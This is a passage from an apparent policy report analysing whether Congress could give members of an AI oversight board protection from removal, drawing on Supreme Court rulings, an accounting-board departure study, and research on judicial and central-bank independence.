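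For an AI oversight board, even this protection would be much weaker than impeachment. A President could remove a member after an exchange of letters, and the member would have to persuade a judge that the accusation was a pretext. Experts who have worked in the AI industry often have shareholdings, consulting contracts and years of messages that a hostile official could search for grounds for removal.

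### The test applied to an AI board

The *Slaughter* ruling helps predict, for each power proposed for an AI oversight board, whether Congress could protect the members who hold it. The predictions below assume a new federal body outside the courts. No court has ruled on such a board.

| Power | Could Congress protect the members? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring models that companies submit voluntarily | Probably | Nobody has to do anything |
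| Publishing the results | Probably | The power only informs |
| Setting voluntary standards | Probably | Companies may ignore them |
| Setting binding standards | No | Rules with the force of law |
| Licensing models | No | The agency decides each company's case itself |
| Fining companies | No | A penalty imposed by the agency, or a suit in the government's name |
| Blocking a release | No | An order against a private party, or a request for a court to make one |

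It is harder to tell whether measurement counts as executive power when a company refuses to cooperate. A board that examines only volunteers will miss companies with something to hide. Roberts listed the FTC's investigations together with its power to enforce its findings, so the opinion doesn't settle whether compulsory inspection alone would count as executive. The closest existing comparison is the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and recommends improvements but cannot fine anybody. Sotomayor named it among the agencies the ruling might transform, and Roberts did not respond on that point.

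In 1792 Congress set up a board, including the Chief Justice and several Cabinet members, to check the quality of the new Mint's coins. Sotomayor cited it as an early example of independence from the President. Roberts answered that the President could have ended the Chief Justice's service on the board, though not his service as a judge. If so, even a board that only tested coins was part of the executive branch. The comparison with an AI board isn't exact, because the government was testing its own coins and Congress had not tried to protect the board's members from removal. But it suggests that a testing board would be safer outside the executive branch.

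The legal test has little to do with the harm a company suffers. If the board published a report that a model helps people build weapons, the report could cost the model's maker far more than a fine, even though the board had not ordered anyone to do anything.

A constitutional problem arises when another law gives the measurement automatic consequences. Congress tried this with the federal deficit in 1985. It set annual limits and told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's own auditing office, to report how much spending had to be cut to meet them. The President then had to order exactly those cuts. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It reasoned that the Comptroller General was carrying out the law, because he had to interpret it and exercise judgement in applying it, and that an official whom Congress can remove may not do that. Roberts quoted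 the *Bowsher* opinion when he described the FTC's powers in *Slaughter*.

Hassabis's plan to make the tests a condition of sale would run into the same difficulty if a government board did the testing, because the testers would decide what counts as a pass and a failing result would keep a product off the market. For the same reason, the people who calculate a model's danger score would be more than technicians even if a statute banned every model above a certain score.

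In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury trial when the agency seeks a fine. An AI board might therefore have to sue in an ordinary court to impose some of its fines. That would be fairer to the companies, but it wouldn't protect the board's members from removal, since deciding whom to sue is also executive power.

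### A real court

Congress can create a new court under Article III and give its judges life tenure. It has done so for specialised subjects before, as with the Court of International Trade, which hears customs and tariff disputes.

A federal court can decide only cases and controversies, meaning disputes between parties with something at stake. Judges could not test models on their own initiative, write general standards or publish an opinion on a model that nobody had sued over. If the government wanted to stop a release, its lawyers would ask the court for an order, and a judge whom the President could not fire would decide. This would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary had its models switched off without a hearing.

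Life-tenured judges would protect companies against unjustified orders, but they would be much less effective if the President wanted to help a favoured company release a model that testers consider dangerous. The Justice Department could decline to file a case, and the judges could do little without one. *Slaughter* confirms that the President decides whom to sue, and private citizens usually cannot sue until they can show that the model has harmed them or is about to.

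The Commerce Court is an unhappy precedent for a specialised court that deals with one powerful industry. Congress created it in 1910 to review decisions about railways and closed it three years later. In 1913 the Senate removed one of its judges, Robert Archbald, for business dealings with litigants.

### Judges with a second job

Congress has sometimes given additional duties to judges who already have life tenure. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978, has eleven members, whom the Chief Justice selects from sitting federal judges. Each serves a single term of up to seven years and remains a judge elsewhere. They rule on government requests for secret surveillance and usually hear only the government's side.

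A similar panel could decide whether an AI board's staff may inspect an unreleased model, or whether a company must delay a launch for some weeks. The President could still easily fire the investigators, but not the judges who approved the order. Secrecy would help protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details. A one-sided hearing would be a poor choice for a launch delay, because the company can explain its own tests and could lose a lot of money while it waits. The judges would also depend on the government's experts to explain the science, unless Congress gave the court its own.

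In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) the Supreme Court went further and allowed judges to help write rules. It upheld the Sentencing Commission, an independent body in the judicial branch that sets guidelines for criminal sentences. At least three of the commission's seven voting members had to be federal judges, and the President could remove members only for good cause. The Court approved this arrangement largely because sentencing had long been judges' work and the commission's rules guided courts. That reasoning would be hard to extend to safety standards for AI companies, because those standards have no special connection with the courts.

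A judge who joins a board like the Sentencing Commission keeps life tenure as a judge, but not necessarily the seat on the board. On Roberts's account of the coin-testing board, the President could remove the judge from the board whenever its work belonged to the executive branch. The judge would still have a secure job on the court, and so less reason to fear dismissal than an ordinary member.

### A body under Congress

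The Comptroller General has the strongest tenure in the federal government outside the courts. The President appoints the Comptroller General to a single fifteen-year term with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders recommend candidates. Congress can end the term early by impeachment or by a joint resolution on specified grounds, including permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. The President can veto the resolution but cannot dismiss the Comptroller General alone. Congress has never removed one.

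An AI testing office on this pattern fits what Roberts said about agencies that assist Congress. It could examine models, report publicly and advise on legislation, but *Bowsher* would bar it from doing more. Dropping removal by joint resolution, leaving only impeachment, would answer the objection in *Bowsher*, because Congress would no longer have a special power to remove the official. But it wouldn't help a board that enforced rules, because *Slaughter* would require that the President be able to fire its members.

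The office would have trouble getting access to models. Its own lawyers could not sue AI companies to enforce the law, because *Buckley* treats such suits as executive work. Congress could issue subpoenas for it, but that process is slow and depends on which party controls the committee. Without a subpoena, the companies would decide what to hand over.

A law allowing removal only by impeachment might also leave no way to remove the board's members. Congress can impeach them only if they count as civil officers, and people who merely investigate and report may not hold enough authority to qualify. Congress could avoid this by having the President appoint the members, as with the Comptroller General, or by writing a separate removal procedure.

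In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to read life tenure into the law that created a customs official's post, observing that no civil officer other than a judge had ever held office for life. Congress would have to grant life tenure to members of an AI board in unmistakable terms. Doing so would be new, since even the Comptroller General has a fixed term.

### The central bank's exception, and private bodies

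Supporters of an AI oversight board might claim the Federal Reserve's exception, arguing that political interference in AI safety could be as disastrous as political interference in money, and that even the appearance of interference would make test results worthless. Roberts accepted a similar argument about interest rates, but only because he could connect it to the banks of 1791 and 1816, and AI testing has no precedent from that era. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and got no clear answer. Giving the job to the Federal Reserve itself would not work either. According to a footnote in the *Cook* opinion, the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy", and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that it remains uncertain how much executive power even the existing Federal Reserve may hold.

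A private body, like Thomas's proposed board, can set whatever tenure it likes in its own rules. Roberts gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples of organisations with congressional charters but no executive power. But if Congress sets up the body and has government officials choose its members, courts may still treat them as federal officers. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the parties agreed that the members of a nominally private accounting regulator were federal officers. The Court struck down their two layers of protection from removal, under which they could be removed only for cause by commissioners who were themselves thought to be removable only for cause.

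A private board with real power over companies also needs a federal agency above it that can approve its rules and review its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. Under the plan Bessent helped develop, the same commission would supervise the AI body. The President can now fire the commission's members at will. Even if the private board's members had life tenure, a President could tell the commissioners to reject the board's rules or reverse its decisions, and could fire them if they refused.

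### Promises, junior officials and an amendment

History gives some support to Sunstein's idea of a public promise by the President. Gorsuch points out that the law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission never formally protected its members from removal, yet they were independent in practice until the ruling in *Slaughter*. But Presidents followed this custom when courts and politicians assumed it was law. A President would be making a promise about AI after the Court had said that Presidents need not keep it, and the next President would not have made that promise.

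A formal regulation would protect the board somewhat better than a speech. In 1973 the Justice Department issued one that protected the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, from dismissal except for extraordinary improprieties. Robert Bork, the acting head of the department, fired Cox that October on President Nixon's orders. The next year, in *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court said that the government had to obey such a regulation while it was in force. But a President can have a regulation repealed, and after *Slaughter* a court might not enforce even one that was still in force.

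Congress could instead make the board's members inferior officers under the Commerce Secretary. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the removal of such officials. Lower courts are now working out whether that decision still holds. Another Lawfare article describes how District Judge Michael Nachmanoff had to consider the question in *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*, which involved a dismissed official. A dispute about immigration judges raises the same question, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court would take up the firing of two such judges in the autumn. In July, the Association of Administrative Law Judges (2026) filed a brief in *Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, urging the Federal Circuit to rule for two petitioners whom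 the Merit Systems Protection Board had turned down.

It is unclear whether officials who mainly decide disputes can be protected from removal. In December 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears complaints from federal employees, and of the National Labor Relations Board. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025), the court found that both boards exercised enough executive power to make their members' protection from removal invalid. Six months later Roberts left open the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. An AI tribunal that only decided appeals might qualify as such a court, if protection for those courts survives.

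Even if *Perkins* survives, inferior officers must have a superior who can correct them. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that patent judges in the executive branch had too much final authority for inferior officers, and it gave the agency's director the power to review their decisions. If an AI board's members were inferior officers, a member could keep the job while the Commerce Secretary overturned the member's finding about a model.

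A constitutional amendment would settle the question. It would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states, and the states last ratified a newly proposed amendment in 1971. The Court could also reverse itself, as it did on *Humphrey's Executor* after 91 years.

Congress could make things worse by passing a life-tenure law without planning for the courts to strike the tenure down. When the justices find a protection against removal unconstitutional, they usually strike out that provision and leave the rest of the law in force. An AI commission designed to be independent would then keep its power to license and fine, but under the President's control. Gorsuch adds that Congress would struggle to take the power back, because the President could veto the attempt. Lawmakers could guard against this by stating in the original law that the commission's coercive powers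 lapse if a court strikes down its members' protection against removal.

### Does more power always mean less tenure?

As a working rule, the more coercive power a new federal agency has, the less tenure Congress can give its board, but the tenure does not shrink gradually. A board that issues a single binding rule appears to lose its protection as completely as the FTC, which enforces some 80 statutes. Congress has a good deal of freedom to protect a board that lacks such power.

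Whether US law allows officials to be protected from removal depends mainly on whether they use the President's power. The ability to coerce people is the most common sign that they do, but some officials who have it are still protected. Federal judges can send people to prison, yet they have the strongest tenure of any officials because they use a different power. The governors of the Federal Reserve can fine banks and have fourteen-year terms, an exception based on the institution's history. CAISI's directors had no power to punish or block anyone, but they came and went within months because the law permits protection for testers without requiring it. Separating the measuring of models from decisions about them therefore has a legal attraction as well as a practical one.

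State governments are another exception. Article II governs only the federal government, so California or New York could create an AI board with power to fine companies and give its members long, protected terms, as far as the state's constitution allowed. Neither the governor nor the President could fire them. AI companies would then have good reason to ask Congress to override the state's law.

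## Whether protection from removal changes what officials do

The legal argument over removal rests on the assumption that officials do their jobs differently when someone can fire them at will. The majority and the dissenters in *Slaughter* both made this assumption, and neither side has had to prove it. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (Jones, Lindley and Smith, 2025) pointed out that justices on both sides had relied on it for years and that very little research had tested it. If the assumption is wrong, limiting removal to impeachment would do little to change how an AI oversight board acts, even where Congress could lawfully do so.

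### The scholars who doubt it

The Supreme Court has said that an official will "fear" and "obey" whoever can remove them. Sitaraman (2020), in *The Political Economy of the Removal Power*, calls this a contested theory of management. Political scientists have spent decades describing how Presidents and Congress steer officials without firing them, for example through budgets or control over lawsuits. A President also has leverage over an official who wants a better job next. Sitaraman adds that nobody can fire the justices, so if they pay any attention to public opinion, the threat of dismissal cannot be the only thing that disciplines people in office.

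Dismissal also gives a President only imprecise control over officials, Huq argues in *Removal as a political question*. A President sees results rather than effort, and often cannot tell whether a policy failed because officials were idle or because the problem was hard. Presidents will therefore dismiss some good officials and keep some bad ones. Dismissals are also public and hurt the President politically. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign unless President George W. Bush changed an electronic surveillance programme. Bush backed down, although he apparently thought the programme central to national security. Huq concludes that Presidents usually get more control by choosing the right officials than by firing the wrong ones later.

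Huq's point about information holds for a President who wants good work, but much less for one who wants a particular answer. A President would struggle to judge whether an AI oversight board had tested a model carefully, but could easily see that the board had failed it. Another of Huq's arguments applies better to such a board. Officials will learn skills that are useful only in their present job if they expect to keep it and to have some say in it. So the threat of dismissal could leave a board with less expertise even if nobody is ever dismissed.

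*Conventions of Agency Independence* (Vermeule 2013) argues that legal protection from removal is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, was independent in practice without any protection in law. The laws that created the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Election Commission also don't say that Presidents need a reason to dismiss members. In 1996, a Congressional Research Service specialist counted at least thirteen such agencies. The law protects the governors of the Federal Reserve, but it doesn't protect the chair's position as chair. Presidents, judges and lawyers still treated these officials as independent.

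Vermeule's explanation is that politicians follow conventions, unwritten rules they obey because others would punish a breach or because they believe in the rules themselves. When George W. Bush dismissed several US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts, he broke no law about their tenure but drew heavy criticism for compromising their independence.

The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between unions and employers, is an example of the reverse. The law allows the President to remove its members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Congress expected them to be impartial. In practice, lawyers describe each member as "union-side" or "management-side", and members vote fairly reliably with the party of the President who appointed them. Vermeule attributes this to appointments and to the structure of the interests the board oversees. The SEC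 deals with many different businesses and problems, while the labour board faces two organised, opposing camps. An AI oversight board could easily end up similarly divided between companies and safety campaigners. Life tenure would not prevent that, and it would keep each side's appointees in place longer.

Conventions can also fail quickly. Vermeule wrote in 2013 that it was unimaginable for a President to fire the Federal Reserve's chair without serious cause. In 2025 a President tried to fire one of its governors over a mortgage form. In *Removal* (2014), Rao disagrees with Vermeule, arguing that the power to remove officials is both necessary and sufficient for presidential control. But Rao focuses mainly on what the Constitution requires and doesn't measure what officials do.

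### A natural experiment at the accounting board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after Enron and other corporate scandals. It is a fairly good stand-in for an AI oversight board because its five members supervise a technical industry that a few large firms dominate. The SEC appoints them to staggered five-year terms. The SEC could dismiss them only for good cause until the *Free Enterprise Fund* ruling of June 2010, and has since been able to dismiss them at will.

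Jones and colleagues used the ruling as a natural experiment. It came from a regulated firm's challenge, not from anything board members had done about leaving, so it acted somewhat like an outside shock. They measured early departure, meaning that a member resigned or was dismissed before the scheduled end of a term.

Officials everywhere in Washington might have begun to leave sooner after 2010 for other reasons, so the researchers also compared the board with seven agencies that kept their protection throughout. Their data cover 141 completed terms from October 2002 to March 2023.

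| Agency | Completed terms | Early departures before the ruling | Early departures after it | Share of terms that ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting board (lost its protection in 2010) | 25 | 2 | 7 | 36% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 17 | 3 | 2 | 29% |
| Chemical Safety Board | 18 | 1 | 6 | 39% |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 25 | 3 | 6 | 36% |
| Four others, including the National Labor Relations Board | 56 | 0 | 1 | 2% |

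This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change at the protected agencies to estimate what would have happened at the accounting board without the ruling, and counts any further change as the ruling's effect. As a rough example from the table, early departures at the seven protected agencies a little more than doubled, from 7 to 15. With the same proportional increase, the accounting board's departures would have risen from 2 to about 4. It had 7, so the ruling might account for the other 3.

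This comparison is valid only if departures from the accounting board would have followed the same path as the others' had the Court ruled differently, an assumption researchers call parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, but the best available evidence for it is that the departures had moved together before 2010.

Jones and colleagues then estimated the effect with a Cox proportional-hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. For each month, it estimates the risk that a member leaves, given that the member is still there:

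risk in month t = baseline risk in month t × exp(a·board + b·after + c·board·after)

Here "board" equals 1 for a member of the accounting board and 0 for everyone else, and "after" equals 1 in the months that follow the ruling. The number c measures the change at the accounting board beyond the change elsewhere. The ruling multiplied the risk by exp(c), so it had no effect if c is zero. Dividing the terms into months produces 7,584 observations, but only 31 terms ended in an early departure.

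### What the accounting board study found

Averaged over the whole period after the ruling, the estimated risk of early departure rose by 35 to 77 per cent, depending on the version of the model, but none of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. They are also very imprecise. In the simplest version, the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of about three-quarters to a risk nine times as high.

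In a graph of the departures, the effect appeared to have come late, so Jones and colleagues estimated it separately for blocks of roughly four years. They found no effect from June 2010 to May 2018. From June 2018 to March 2023, they estimated c at 1.553. Since exp(1.553) is 4.73, the risk was 4.7 times what it would otherwise have been, which the study reports as a statistically significant increase of 373 per cent.

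Nothing changed at the accounting board in June 2018. The last block starts then because shorter blocks contained too few departures for the model to work. The board's pattern of departures was similar to that of the other agencies until November 2020, when Joe Biden won the presidency. By March 2023 all five of its members had left early, compared with two early departures at the seven other agencies combined.

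The 373 per cent largely reflects one political decision to clear out one board. In May 2021 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders urged the SEC's new chair to replace the board, complaining that its enforcement actions had fallen by 63 per cent under its chair, William Duhnke. Within days the SEC, which by then had a Democratic majority, voted to remove Duhnke and announced that it would seek candidates for the other seats. Its two Republican commissioners objected to the process but accepted that the 2010 ruling allowed it. The figure is therefore good evidence that a board can be cleared out once the protection has gone, but weak evidence of how often that would happen.

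Jones and colleagues read the long delay as a sign that protection matters only under some conditions. As long as both parties want an agency to be independent, nobody tries to fire its members and the legal protection is redundant. When that agreement breaks down, the protection starts to keep members in office, which favours whichever party likes the agency's current direction. They think this helps both sides of the constitutional dispute, since one can call the protection vital in a crisis and the other can call it a partisan advantage.

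That theory fits the data, though it was devised after the results were known. If it is right, the founders of an AI oversight board could not learn from its first few years whether its members needed protection. A decade without open conflict could mean either that the protection was working or that no one had tested it.

### Departures are not decisions

The study measures departures, which Jones and colleagues chose because they are easy to observe and to compare between agencies. They acknowledge that the decisions of those who stay matter too, but the study doesn't measure those. If the accounting board's members had begun to consult the SEC before every controversial inspection after 2010, nobody would have had a reason to fire them, and the data would look the same. Eight years without extra departures could therefore mean that members stayed independent or that they lost their independence.

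The protected agencies raise a similar difficulty. The energy commission never lost its protection, yet 9 of its 25 terms ended early, the same as at the accounting board. Nobody left the labour board early in more than twenty years, although Vermeule treats it as the clearest case of a protected agency that is not independent. Of the 24 people in the data who left early and whose party the researchers could identify, half left under a President of their own party. People also leave for better jobs or because they are exhausted.

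It is also unclear how far the result applies to other bodies. The accounting board is unusually easy to clear out because the SEC can fill its empty seats by itself, whereas most federal boards need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. But the SEC needs a majority of its commissioners to dismiss anybody, while a President can act alone. A private AI board under the SEC, as in the plan that Bessent helped to develop, would resemble the accounting board closely enough for the study to be a direct warning.

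Two earlier studies described by Jones and colleagues offer little more help, because neither separates the effect of removal rules from that of other differences between agencies. In a survey by Neal Devins and David Lewis, leaders of independent agencies did not appear especially expert, influential or independent compared with leaders of ordinary executive agencies. Roberta Romano compared four independent agencies and linked the unusual structure of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to less transparency.

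### Judges who have to keep their seats

Research on judges comes closer to measuring decisions, because prison sentences can be compared by length. In 39 American states, trial judges must periodically face the voters. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, reasoned that voters know almost nothing about these judges, so a single publicised case can decide an election. The cases that become notorious nearly always involve a lenient sentence and a criminal who offended again. They therefore expected judges who want to stay in office to become harsher as an election approaches, whatever the judges or the voters think about punishment in general.

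Huber and Gordon tested whether judges' sentencing changes as a vote on keeping them in office approaches, using 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent, and they seldom lose. Judges in the same district are often at different points in their ten years, which helps separate the effect of an approaching vote from general changes in sentencing. Sentences grew significantly longer as the vote came closer. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to this effect, or about 1 to 1.5 months per case.

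In a 2013 study, Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found a larger effect in Washington State. Sentences for serious crimes were around 10 per cent longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Much of the difference came from judges going above the range in the sentencing guidelines, which they did about 50 per cent more often at the end of the cycle.

The pattern is less common than these studies suggest. *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (Dippel and Poyker, 2019) applied one method to ten states and about 119,000 serious cases. It confirmed the cycle in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, which earlier researchers had studied. It ruled out the cycle in Georgia, Kentucky and Minnesota, and the data were inconclusive in Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee. Virginia, where judges are appointed and come up for reappointment every eight years,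 served as a kind of control. Sentencing there showed no significant change as reappointment approached, and the estimate pointed, if anything, towards shorter sentences.

Dippel and Poyker's best explanation is electoral competition. Judges change their sentencing where campaigns attract many donors and challengers, but mostly don't where they can expect to keep their seats. Competition doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Kentucky's judges face challengers about as often as Washington's do, and the sample is only ten states. But it suggests that the risk of losing the job matters more than the formal rule. Virginia's judges, for example, serve eight-year terms but are almost always reappointed, so they have little reason to fear losing their jobs.

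For an AI oversight board, a renewable term would be most dangerous if reappointment were in doubt, as it would be if companies or a President with a grudge had a say in it. Voters would push the board toward caution, because they would notice a dangerous model it had passed but rarely hear of a safe one it had held back. The company that made the safe model would know, and would push the board toward approval. Some members might hold firm and lose reappointment. According to *Electoral Connection in Court*, judges whose districts grew more conservative did not change their sentencing, and they won re-election less often.

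These studies are the strongest evidence that job security changes decisions, but they specifically support freeing officials from having to seek reappointment. Both life tenure and a single nonrenewable term do that.

### Auditioning for a better job

Life tenure removes the fear of losing a post, but officials can still want a higher one. In *Courting the President* (2016), Ryan Black and Ryan Owens studied this among federal appeal judges, all of whom had life tenure. They compared judges who were plausible candidates for the Supreme Court with judges who were not, both while a seat on the Court was open and while none was. The logic is the same as in the accounting board study, because the judges with no hope of promotion show what would have happened anyway.

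While a seat was open, the contenders became more likely to vote in line with the President's preferences and to rule for the federal government in cases where it was a party. They also wrote more dissents, perhaps to get noticed. The other judges showed no such change. The effect on the law as a whole is probably modest, because the contenders are a small minority of appeal court judges and vacancies are rare. The finding still matters because these judges shifted towards the President even though the President could not have punished them.

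A much larger share of members on an AI oversight board than of judges would have a better job to hope for. A President considers only a handful of judges for a Supreme Court vacancy, which may come once in several years, while AI companies hire all the time and would each value a member who knows their models well. Life tenure would make those jobs less attractive only to members who meant to stay for life.

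### Central bank governors who left early

Central banks are the other place where researchers have compared legal protection with what happens in office. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the best-known study in 1992, covering 72 countries. They scored each country's law on matters such as the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal, and counted how often the governor changed.

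In industrial countries, inflation was lower where the central bank had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence had almost no relationship to inflation, but countries that replaced their central bank governors more often had higher inflation. Argentina was the extreme case. Its law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign when the government or even just the finance minister changed, and in the 1980s they lasted about a year on average.

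Turnover is an imperfect measure, because a governor who always obeys the finance minister may serve for decades. Turnover and inflation also affect each other. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan later found, with data on 137 countries, that high inflation makes a governor more likely to lose the job. But the Argentine example shows how a fixed term can fail without anyone breaking the law, because the governors resigned. Even a rule that allows removal only by impeachment cannot stop a member from resigning when everyone expects it.

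### The technical officials dismissed in 2025

The accounting board study, which ended in March 2023, describes legal protection as still a meaningful buffer for the seven other agencies at that date, but one that the dismissals of 2025 were wearing away. Piper counted those dismissals in *Dismantling Independence*, written for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service before the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*. In little more than a year, President Trump had fired or tried to fire 20 members of boards whose laws required a reason for removal. These firings and attempts affected 12 of the 17 full-time boards with such laws.

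Two of the agencies in Jones and colleagues' protected group were among them. The labour board lacked a quorum for several months and could not decide cases. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission, Trump removed three Democrats in May 2025 and a Republican then resigned, which left one commissioner out of five. That commissioner has since changed how the agency weighs costs and benefits so that it places a lower value on children's lives. The dismissals there did lead to different decisions, although the remaining commissioner might already have wanted the change but lacked the votes.

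Three other cases from 2025 involved people whose main job was technical judgement. Each had a different degree of legal protection.

In June, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee of outside experts that advises the government on vaccines. Its members had fixed terms, but the secretary could remove them at will. Kennedy named eight replacements two days later. In December the new committee voted to end the long-standing recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. It advised that parents decide with a doctor when the mother tests negative.

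The Commissioner of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, had a four-year term and no protection against dismissal. On 1 August her bureau reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump fired her the same day and accused her of rigging the numbers, without giving evidence. Her deputy, a career official, took over. In September the White House withdrew its first nominee to replace her, after economists of both parties had criticised the choice.

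Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had the most protection, because the law allowed the President to remove him only for cause. Trump dismissed him in June without alleging cause, and a White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. Hanson's protection did not keep him in office longer than McEntarfer, who had none.

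The vaccine committee is the clearest example of dismissals that changed technical advice, because the whole membership changed and a major recommendation followed within six months. McEntarfer's case is closest to what a member of an AI oversight board might fear, because one unwelcome published result triggered her dismissal, and a board that tests models would publish such results routinely. But these cases include only people who lost their posts, so they cannot show how many officials a legal protection has saved, or how many softened a finding to avoid dismissal.

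Judges are a more informative comparison. In the same months, the President lost case after case in the federal courts but dismissed none of the judges. Hanson's protection, like any that Congress might give a federal AI board, depended on a statute that the President's lawyers could challenge, and they had no such argument for removing the judges.

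## Political pressure that does not need removal

The President could not dismiss the federal judges who ruled against him in 2025 and 2026, and a member of an AI oversight board with the same tenure would be just as hard to dismiss. But politicians have other ways to influence an office's decisions, besides choosing its members. The Constitution protects judges against only a few of them, and a board that Congress created by ordinary law would have even less protection.

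| Tool | Who can use it | Against federal judges? | Against a board created by statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing the office | Congress | Yes for the lower courts, though lawyers dispute whether the judges lose their posts | Yes |
| Adding seats | Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Narrowing the work | Congress, and often the President alone for an executive agency | Yes, within limits that remain unclear | Yes |
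| Cutting staff and equipment | Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting members' pay | Congress | No | Yes |
| Leaving seats empty | President or Senate | Yes | Yes |
| Investigating members | Justice Department or Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Ignoring findings | President and other officials | No, once a court has issued an order | Yes, unless the statute gives findings legal force |

If pressuring the board requires an act of Congress, the President must sign it unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. This requirement is a real obstacle when different parties hold the White House and Congress. It also protects the board's tenure, which would rest on a statute that a later Congress could amend.

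### Sixteen judgeships that Congress abolished

In early 1801 the Federalists had lost the election but still controlled Congress for a few more weeks. They passed a law creating sixteen circuit judgeships, and President John Adams quickly gave the posts to Federalists for life, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Judiciary Act of 1801* recounts. The law spared Supreme Court justices the long journeys to sit in regional courts, but it also put Adams's allies on the bench just before Thomas Jefferson took office.

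Jefferson's party repealed the law on 8 March 1802, abolishing the judgeships it had created. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Landmark Legislation*, Jefferson's supporters argued that Congress could abolish lower courts because it could establish them. The judges and their supporters replied that a statute could not remove a judge who served during good behaviour. In April Congress cancelled the Supreme Court's June session, so the justices would not meet until the following February. Federalists suspected that Congress wanted to delay a ruling until the new system was running.

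Chief Justice John Marshall privately doubted that the repeal was constitutional. He wrote to the other justices, found that most of them thought they had to go back to circuit duty, and gave way. In March 1803 the Court decided *Stuart v. Laird*, a debt case that had begun in one of the abolished courts. The justices upheld the transfer of the case to a new court. They also rejected the objection to their circuit duties, because several years of practice had settled a reading of the Constitution too strong "to be shaken or controlled". They never decided whether the sixteen judges had lawfully lost their posts.

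Congress has been gentler since. When it closed the Commerce Court in 1913, the court's judges stayed on the bench. But that is only a custom, and it concerns judges. The sixteen could at least cite the words "good Behaviour" in the Constitution. If Congress repealed the law that created an AI oversight board, the board's members would have only the repealed law to cite.

### Adding seats and taking away cases

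Franklin Roosevelt tried to outnumber his opponents on the Supreme Court, which had struck down several of his economic laws. In February 1937 he asked Congress to let him appoint one extra justice for every long-serving justice who had reached seventy and did not retire, up to six. Six of the nine were old enough, so the Court could have grown to fifteen.

If a board has n members and a of them already agree with the President, the President needs more than n − 2a new seats to gain a majority. Roosevelt had three fairly reliable supporters among the nine justices, so four new justices would have been enough. On an AI oversight board of seven with three sympathetic members, two new members would be enough.

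Roosevelt's court-packing plan failed even though his party dominated the Senate, which sent it back to committee in July 1937 by 70 votes to 20. By then the Court had begun to uphold economic regulation, and historians still argue about whether the threat influenced that change. Justice Owen Roberts cast the decisive vote in the first of these cases in private in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan, which counts against the view that the announcement changed his vote.

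The Supreme Court's standing with the public and with Roosevelt's own party protected it from his plan to add justices, and a new AI board would not have that standing. In 1947 Congress enlarged the National Labor Relations Board from three members to five as part of a much larger law on trade unions. Harry Truman, who had vetoed the law, then chose the two new members. So adding seats gives Congress the board it wants only if the President agrees with it about who should fill them.

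Congress can also take cases away from judges without removing the judges. In 1867 the army, which then governed much of the defeated South, arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, over articles attacking its rule. McCardle appealed to the Supreme Court under a recent law on habeas corpus, the procedure courts use to free people held unlawfully. After the justices had heard arguments, Congress feared they would strike down military government altogether and repealed the provision that allowed the appeal, overriding President Andrew Johnson's veto. In *Ex parte McCardle* (1869) the Court unanimously dismissed the case because it no longer had the power to decide it. Later that year it held that prisoners could still bring habeas corpus cases to it by an older route.

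A President can narrow the work of an executive agency without any vote. CAISI published an evaluation of a Chinese model on 1 May 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It told the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process to measure what the models can do in cyberattacks, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. A few days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

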